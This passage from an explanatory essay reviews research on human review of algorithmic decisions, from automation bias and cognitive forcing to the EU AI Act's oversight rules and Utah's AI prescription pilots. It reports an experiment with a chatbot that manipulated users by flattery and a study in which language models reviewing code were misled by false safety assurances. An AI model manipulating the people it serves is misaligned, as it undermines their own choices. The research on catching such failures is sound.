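Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same experiments in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, with slightly more encouraging results. Only 10 of the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis included experiments in which participants learned the right answer after each case. With this feedback, human-AI pairs tended to beat the better of the two alone (by 0.12), and without it they tended to fall short (by 0.17), although neither average clearly differed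 from zero. The poor results may therefore come partly from giving participants no chance to learn when the AI fails, though judges and hotline workers rarely get that chance either.

### Making people think first

One remedy is to add steps that make reviewers think before they can accept the advice, which psychologists call cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such steps on 199 people recruited online, who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly three times out of four. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button. The three steps worked about equally well.

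| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion at once | With a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing steps undid less than half of the harm from wrong suggestions and barely changed overall accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the figures imply that accuracy on the other three-quarters, where its advice was right, fell from about 72% to 67%. If the same rates held for a tool that was wrong one time in twenty, the forcing steps would lower overall accuracy by nearly four percentage points.

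Forcing steps also take time and can lose users' goodwill. A reviewer with 100 cases a day would spend 50 minutes on 30-second waits. Participants found the versions with forcing steps more complex, and the more they liked or trusted a version, the worse they did when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues also report that people who enjoy effortful thinking gained more on the whole task, which included choosing a replacement ingredient. People who enjoy it less improved about as much at finding the ingredient to replace.

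Later tests have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics such as flattery. Without protection, people went along with the chatbot in 72% of their choices. A warning at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 54%. A group that had to write a reply to the same warning did not clearly do better than the group with no protection. Each group had only 30 people, so the test could have missed a modest benefit, and the choices had no real consequences. *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues on mental health emergencies, in which forcing steps failed to counter biased advice from an AI.

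A forcing step gives the reviewer time to use what she knows, but it doesn't give her new facts. It could help with the meals because the AI's mistakes involved missing an ingredient that anyone could see on the plate. A judge who has to write down a defendant's chance of reoffending before seeing the score will benefit only if she has read or heard something that the tool didn't use. She may also cling to her first estimate, as people did in the experiments on advice, and so make less use of a good score.

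### Showing how sure the machine is

A reviewer could spend her time better if she knew which of the tool's outputs were doubtful. In *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023) asked 201 people to identify plants and animals in 32 photographs by choosing from six labels. They answered once alone and once with the AI's ranking of the labels. About half also saw the probability the AI assigned to each label.

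| Correct answers | People alone | With ranked labels | With labels and probabilities | AI's first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | 27% | 46% | 53% | 58% |
| Animals | 48% | 59% | 63% | 62% |
| All photographs | 36% | 52% | 57% | 59% |

The probabilities made people more accurate without making them much more confident, so their overconfidence shrank from about five percentage points to one. Overall, they still did no better than they would have by always picking the AI's first choice. They came closest to beating that strategy with animals, which they knew more about. For five photographs the AI's list left out the right label, so the researchers added it with a probability below 1%. Only people who recognised the species had a good reason to choose it.

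Misleading confidence labels can remove most of the benefit of advice. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 hard logic puzzles. After each first answer, people saw a simulated AI's answer, which was right half the time, labelled as high, medium or low confidence. When the label fitted the answer (high for a right one, low for a wrong one), the advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points. When the labels were reversed, the gain was only 2 points. People whose first answer was wrong mostly switched to the AI's right answer if it was labelled high confidence, but mostly did not switch if it was labelled low.

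No group in this experiment saw the advice without labels, so the experiment shows that people follow confidence labels but not whether the labels help. Across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference to how well human-AI pairs did. This could be partly because the models' confidence is often too high, as the tests of their calibration found.

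An accurate warning that a tool is unsure helps only reviewers who can improve on its answer. If a tool is right in 55% of the cases it marks as doubtful, a reviewer who would be right in 70% of them should decide those cases herself, but one who would be right in 50% should still follow the tool unless she can find out more about the case. In a pilot for the puzzle experiment, people working alone solved only about 26% of the puzzles, so knowing that the AI was unsure gave participants a reason to doubt its answer without giving them a better one.

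### Explanations

In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Designers often add explanations to help people notice faulty reasoning, but a fluent explanation can make a wrong answer look well founded, as the cited sources seem to have done for the dermatology doctors.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suggest that people skip an explanation when checking it takes about as much work as solving the problem. To test this, they ran five experiments in which 731 people looked for the right exit from a maze. A simulated AI named one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, the screen also highlighted the AI's route, which passed through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

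In small and medium mazes, people accepted wrong answers about as often with the highlighted route as without it. The route made them accept fewer in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares across, where following the line was much easier than solving the maze. The same route written out as directions ("left, up, right") didn't help, because tracing it was tedious. When the line changed colour after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer.

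The highlighted route works so well because it is a complete proof that anyone can check by eye. An explanation of a risk score is usually a list of the facts that raised it, such as two earlier arrests. The reviewer can check whether the arrests happened, so the list could help her catch errors like the missing family histories in Allegheny County. But the list can't show whether the defendant will reoffend, and she needs other evidence about him to judge that.

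Newer syntheses support this cautious view. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled comparisons covering 7,706 participants and found that adding explanations to AI advice gave little benefit beyond that of the advice alone. Studies at higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller.

Feedback may make explanations more useful. In the analysis by Berger and colleagues, human-AI pairs with explanations but no feedback did worse than the better partner alone by 0.31 standard deviations. Pairs with both did better by 0.30, though that figure is based on only 24 results and could be due to chance. People who find out afterwards whether the AI was right can learn which explanations to distrust, but the experiments with feedback may also have differed from the others in other ways.

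### Signals about where to look

A tool can also point out an important decision without recommending an answer. On the Wharton School's website, Poulidis, Ge and colleagues describe an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held master titles. In some games, an AI revealed the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only marked those moments as important, and in the rest the players had no help.

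Players who saw the best move did best on that move, but they made more mistakes on the following moves and took longer over them. Players who were only warned that the moment was important improved less at first but played better afterwards. Both kinds of help were better than none. The warning alone gave expert players more than 70% of the benefit of seeing the move, and gave weaker players less.

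Chess suits this method unusually well. Everything a player needs is on the board, so a strong player can often find the move by thinking for longer, and the signal is a hint that there is something to find. In child protection, a worker may need evidence from a school or a neighbour to settle a case, so a signal to look harder helps little unless the worker has time to get it. The chess AI was also extremely accurate, so the experiment can't show how people respond when a tool flags the wrong cases or misses ones it should have flagged.

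*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Their decisions were unbiased without AI. When a biased algorithm recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the algorithm only attached a description to the case, their decisions stayed unbiased.

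This is strong evidence that the form of advice matters, and the participants included professionals. But people may have resisted the bias because they paid little attention to the descriptions. If so, descriptions from a good algorithm would not help them much either.

### Practice with planted errors, and accountability

Reviewers could practise on cases with known answers, including some where the tool's advice contains a planted error. Airports use a similar method. Software adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a harmless bag, and the screener learns at once whether she caught it. Planted errors would give reviewers of risk scores the quick feedback that their real cases lack. They would also make errors common enough to be worth looking for, which matters if people check reliable tools less.

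The evidence that feedback and training help people judge machine advice is mostly indirect. None of the experiments that Berger and colleagues re-analysed randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, so they can't show that feedback caused the better results. Berger's team could follow learning from case to case in just three studies, where people learned to side with a better AI only if they had useful clues about whom to trust. The doctors in Pakistan did worse with altered advice despite their training, but nobody compared them with untrained doctors. An hour of calibration training gave forecasters a small but lasting gain, so a trial with reviewers seems worthwhile.

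Practising on planted errors takes time away from real cases, and somebody has to make sure that none of those errors affects a real family. The planted errors also have to resemble the tool's own, because a reviewer who practises on mistyped numbers may learn to catch only those. Practice can't teach her to see the tool's mistakes if they leave no trace in the file.

Measuring whether the training worked is harder than it looks, because a reviewer can score well by copying the tool. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, work out how much this weakens a test. If copying the AI passes a task with probability c, and the person taking the test passes with probability P, the task provides only this fraction of the information about her that it would provide if copying always failed:

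1 − c/P

If the AI alone passes 80% of the time and the person using it passes 90% of the time, the fraction is 1 − 0.8/0.9, or about 11%. An employer would need nine times as many tasks to measure the person's skill equally well. Cases with planted errors avoid this problem because copying the AI's answer fails on all of them. The test still needs some cases where the AI is right, because otherwise someone who rejects every answer would get full marks.

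Holding people accountable for their results can also get them to check a machine's advice. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that people in a simulated flight task made fewer automation-bias errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or their accuracy. Higher pay can have a similar effect. In one of the maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues paid either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze, and people accepted fewer wrong answers at the higher rate.

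The bonus that Beck and colleagues offered for checking emissions figures made no clear difference. The task may explain this, because effort alone was not enough to find the hardest errors in the figures, whereas anyone who makes the effort can find the error in a maze.

In court, accountability for results would also be lopsided, because a judge can face criticism for releasing someone who commits a crime but hardly ever for jailing someone who would have behaved well. She could protect herself by jailing more people. If Albright is right that a recommendation shields judges from blame, she could also protect herself by following the tool, which is the opposite of what the measure is meant to achieve.

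### Models that defer to tools

An agency could replace the human reviewer with a language model, which can check every case without tiring, but models also rely too much on tools. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had language models look for security flaws in code, with notes from a program that analyses code. Some of the notes were false assurances that a safety check was present. These reduced the share of real flaws that the models found by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same parts of the code.

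False alarms did much less harm than false assurances, which gave the models no reason to look for a missing check. When a note wrongly stated that a check was missing, the models tended to look for it and find it, so their accuracy never fell significantly.

Telling the models to be more careful did not reliably help. The best instruction worked well on the first set of code but failed on new code. Liu and Gao had more success when they made the model check each note against the code in a separate step, then showed it which notes were false. On 300 new pairs of flawed and repaired code, this raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 percentage points, without lowering it when the notes were true. A second model gained about half as much, which could be due to chance.

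The separate check could work because the code shows whether the note is true. A model that reviews a risk score has nothing comparable to check the score against unless someone gives it records that the tool didn't use.

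## Rules for human review and the arithmetic of when it helps

A reviewer can correct some of a tool's errors, but she can also replace right outputs with wrong ones. Lawmakers have mostly assumed that she will do more good than harm.

### What the EU's AI Act asks for

The European Union's AI Act sets stricter duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including many used in policing, courts and public benefits. In the European Commission's current text, *Article 14* requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias as something the provider must enable reviewers to stay aware of.

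Awareness is a modest goal, and even the trained doctors in Pakistan did worse with altered advice. Article 14 sets no target for how many of a system's errors a reviewer should catch, and doesn't require anyone to count them. It also splits the work between the provider, who builds the system, and the deployer, who uses it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this split doesn't match the causes of the bias. A provider can improve the screen but can't control how many cases a deployer gives each reviewer.

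None of this applies yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Lawmakers postponed these duties in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. By October only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out, so the standards bodies may still define effective oversight more precisely.

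### Green's objection

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks most rules for human review rest on a mistake. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies from around the world, including laws, bills and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, fourteen stress the reviewer's freedom to override the machine, and seven ask for "meaningful" oversight without defining it.

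He argues that all three approaches assume an ability that people mostly lack. An agency can get around a ban on "solely" automated decisions by having somebody click "approve". Judges can already override risk scores, and they often do so badly. Policies on meaningful oversight call for reviewers to understand the tool and weigh all the evidence, but explanations can make people trust wrong answers more, and training reduces automation bias without removing it.

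Green also objects that having a human reviewer makes a bad tool look safe and puts the blame for its mistakes on the reviewer. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man because a facial recognition system misidentified him. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the chief and the companies that supplied the system were more responsible than the detective.

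He wants agencies to justify each tool in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to get public approval before using the tool. He doesn't want them to drop human review and let the algorithms decide.

Others share Green's worry, including the economist Johannes Walter, who complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea. But some of the field evidence is more favorable to reviewers than Green is. Green mentions the Allegheny County hotline workers only as an exception, and his article came out before the trial in which child-protection teams did better with a score than the score would have done alone.

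His claim that judging a prediction is harder than making one also depends on the kind of error. A hotline worker can notice that a family's history is missing even if she predicts harm less accurately than the tool. Defenders of oversight can add that it serves purposes besides accuracy, such as giving people someone to appeal to.

Green also finds it odd to ask people to check a tool that predicts better than they do. But a reviewer who is less accurate than the tool can still reduce errors if she overrides it rarely and mostly when it is wrong. How rarely she should override it depends on how often it is wrong.

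### When review lowers the number of errors

Let e be the tool's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and w the share of its right outputs that she wrongly overrides. Without review, the error rate is e. With review it is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

The left-hand term counts the errors she misses and the right-hand term the ones she adds. If both kinds of error cost the same, review helps only when

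c × e > w × (1 − e)

Suppose a tool handles 10,000 cases and gets 500 of them (5%) wrong. A reviewer who wrongly overrides 2% of the 9,500 correct outputs adds 190 errors. If she catches 60% of the tool's errors, 200 remain, for a total of 390. If she catches only 20%, 400 remain and the total is 590, which is more than the 500 without a reviewer. Her review reduces the total only if she catches more than 38% of the tool's errors.

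| Tool error rate | Catch rate | Errors without review | Errors with review | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 500 | 390 | 0.6 |
| 5% | 20% | 500 | 590 | 1.9 |
| 1% | 60% | 100 | 238 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 100 | 278 | 9.9 |

At a 1% error rate, even a reviewer who caught all 100 of the tool's errors would leave 198 errors, because she would wrongly override 2% of the 9,900 right outputs. If she caught 60% of the errors, she could wrongly override no more than about 0.6% of the right outputs and still reduce the total number of errors. A better tool therefore needs a much more careful reviewer, but the experiments suggest that people check a reliable tool less.

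In other words, review helps only when more than half of the reviewer's overrides are right. In the 5% example, the better reviewer is right in 300 of 490 overrides, and the worse one in 100 of 290. A reviewer who overrides cases at random, as most judges in one bail study nearly did, helps only when the tool is wrong more than half the time.

Green reports that European and British regulators warned that a decision might count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the algorithm too often. This guidance looks risky because a reviewer may override the tool just to show that she is paying attention. If the tool is wrong in 1% of cases and she overrides it in 5%, at least four in five of her overrides will be mistakes.

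### When one kind of error is worse

The last column of the table shows how many times worse a tool error must be than a wrong override for review to break even. Suppose a child-protection tool has marked 10,000 reports as safe, and 1% of those children are in danger. With a 60% catch rate, the reviewer finds 60 of the 100 endangered children but also makes 198 wrong overrides, each of which leads to a needless visit to a family. Most people would accept that, since leaving a child in danger is surely more than 3.3 times (198/60) as bad as a needless visit.

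The harms are reversed for reports that the tool marks as dangerous. Wrongly overriding one of these leaves a child in danger, while correcting an error only prevents a needless visit. If the tool is wrong about 5% of 10,000 such reports, the reviewer who catches 60% of errors prevents 300 needless visits but leaves 190 children in danger. If leaving a child in danger is three times as bad as a needless visit, she does more harm than good. It therefore makes sense to let reviewers raise the level of concern freely but require a second opinion to lower it. Allegheny County similarly requires a supervisor's approval to drop a report with the "mandatory" label.

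Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, such as by their faces. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Suppose each checker catches 60% of false matches and wrongly rejects 2% of true ones, and their mistakes are independent. If 5% of 10,000 matches are false, two checkers let through 80 false matches instead of 200, but they reject about 376 true ones instead of 190. Total errors rise from 390 to 456. The second checker is still worthwhile if acting on a false match is at least about one and a half times as bad as rejecting a true one, which is probably the case for an arrest like the one in Detroit. If the checkers tend to make the same mistakes, adding the second one has less effect on both kinds of error.

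### Utah's acne prescriptions

Reviewers can also check fewer cases as evidence about a tool builds up. In October 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reported that the state had approved a Nolla Health system that prescribes acne treatments, with three stages of physician review. Adults answer a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles. The system can choose only from preapproved skin treatments and does not cover severe acne. Utah's approval waives some state rules for twelve months, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) states that the approval is not an endorsement.

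Lund (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, gives the fullest account of the stages:

| Stage | Patients | Physicians' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician checks every case afterwards |
| 3 | All later ones | A physician checks a 10% sample, plus every side effect and every case the system passes to a physician |

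Lund describes the samples as monthly, but ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes them as weekly. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

The agreement target is not very demanding. The company had already reported that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, especially if the physician sees the system's choice before forming her own view. Suppose the system is wrong in 8% of cases, and the physician notices half of those errors and objects to 1% of the right prescriptions. She will agree with it about 95% of the time, so the system could meet the target. Another Utah pilot, for prescription renewals, set higher targets of over 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and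 over 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

### What a clean record can show

The other target, no serious adverse events, sounds stricter. If the true rate of some error is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

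For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

A clean record over 100 patients shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 3%. Over 500 patients, the limit falls to about 0.6%. Serious reactions to acne creams are probably much rarer than that, but the evidence for that is decades of experience with the creams, not the pilot.

These limits assume that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only half, the rate of visible errors is p/2, so the limit doubles to 6/n. A clean record would then be compatible with an error rate of up to 6% after 100 patients and up to 1.2% after 500. The cases may also not be independent. If the system misreads one skin condition and few of the early patients have it, 500 clean cases are little evidence of how accurate the system is for patients who do.

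Sampling in the final stage is even weaker at finding rare errors. If the system issues 1,000 prescriptions a month for nine months and one in 1,000 is seriously wrong, there will be about nine serious errors. Physicians who check a random tenth of the prescriptions have a 59% chance of seeing at least one, but only a 36% chance of catching one if they notice half the errors they see. Checking every reported side effect will improve those odds, but only for errors that patients notice.

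### Borrowing from expert elicitation

Cooke's panels score experts on questions from their own field before relying on their judgement. An agency can likewise score a tool on the agency's own past cases before adopting it, since a tool that worked well in one county may predict badly in another. To measure an error rate of about 5% to within two percentage points, the agency needs roughly 450 cases with known answers, similar to the ones the tool will face.

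Reviewers can record their own view before they see the tool's output. In the trials this reduced over-reliance only somewhat, but the record also shows how often the reviewer would have been right alone, and whether she and the tool tend to be wrong about the same cases. In Utah, the agreement figure would be much more informative if physicians chose a treatment before seeing the system's choice.

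The agency should also keep a log of overrides and what happened afterwards. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, it only has to check whether more than half of the overrides were right. It needs a fair number of overrides to judge this, because a reviewer whose overrides are no better than a coin toss will still get at least 14 out of 20 right about 6% of the time.

The log will have gaps wherever the decision prevents the agency from observing the outcome, as when a judge jails a defendant. An agency can get around this by showing the tool's output for a random share of cases, as the court in Dane County did, or by sending a random share to a reviewer. Either method would also produce the evidence that Green wants agencies to have.

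A second check helps most when its errors differ from those of the first. Utah's two physicians presumably judge the same photographs and questionnaire, so together they catch fewer errors than two independent checks would. Messaging each patient a month later to ask whether their skin had improved would provide different evidence and probably cost less than a second physician.

### Whether to remove the reviewer

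If a tool is wrong in 1% of cases and its reviewer adds more errors than she corrects, the obvious step is to stop reviewing every case. That also saves money and shortens waits, and Nolla's founder argues that it lets people get care they would otherwise go without.

Many doctors and advocates are wary. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter objecting to the state's pilot with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, complains in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor, notes in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that most of the drugs Doctronic covers are low-risk, but warns that one approval quickly leads to others.

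One argument for keeping a reviewer is accountability, since someone should answer for a bad decision. But it makes little sense to hold a reviewer responsible if she can't recognise the tool's errors, and her presence may let the people who chose the tool escape blame. Someone can also accept liability without checking each case. Drug Topics (2026) reports that Doctronic and its physicians have accepted liability for problems its AI causes. A Doctronic physician will remain the named prescriber even after the AI starts deciding alone, though no physician will have looked at the patient's case. Mello adds that courts have not yet worked out who is liable when such a system makes a mistake.

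Appeals are a stronger reason to keep people involved. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) points out that Doctronic's patients can always ask for a human review. Reviewing appeals is more likely to help than reviewing every case, because appealed decisions are more likely to be wrong. Suppose 40% of 1,000 appealed decisions are wrong. The weaker reviewer in the table, who catches 20% of errors and wrongly overrides 2% of right outputs, would correct 80 wrong decisions and overturn 12 right ones. If she reviewed all 10,000 cases, she would raise the number of errors from 500 to 590.

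Green objects that appeals put the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to complain. A child whom a tool wrongly marks as safe won't file an appeal, and a patient may not realise that she got the wrong cream.

Removing the reviewer is hardest to justify when a tool suddenly fails, as Allegheny County's did when its database queries returned zeros. Suppose a fault raises a tool's error rate from 1% to 20%. The better reviewer in the table then prevents 1,040 errors per 10,000 cases, but when the tool is working normally she adds 138. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, reviewing every case helps overall only if the tool is faulty more than about 12% of the time. Random checks find a fault this large with much less work. Someone who checks 100 cases a month and notices half of the errors would see about ten a month during the fault,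 compared with about one every two months normally. Until the next check, however, nobody would stop the wrong decisions.

Random checks do little to prevent rare fatal errors. If one case in 10,000 contains a fatal error, the reviewer who catches 60% of errors makes about 330 wrong overrides for every death she prevents. With acne creams, a wrong override might mean a second-best cream or a wait for an appointment, so 330 of them would be worth accepting to prevent one death. But acne creams hardly ever kill anyone, so the example mostly supports keeping a reviewer for more dangerous drugs.

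The case for ending routine review is therefore strongest where mistakes do little harm, patients can see the results and someone keeps checking a sample of cases. Acne treatment mostly meets these conditions, but child protection doesn't, because a missed case can be fatal and may stay hidden for years, and because the hotline worker hears the call, which the tool has no access to.
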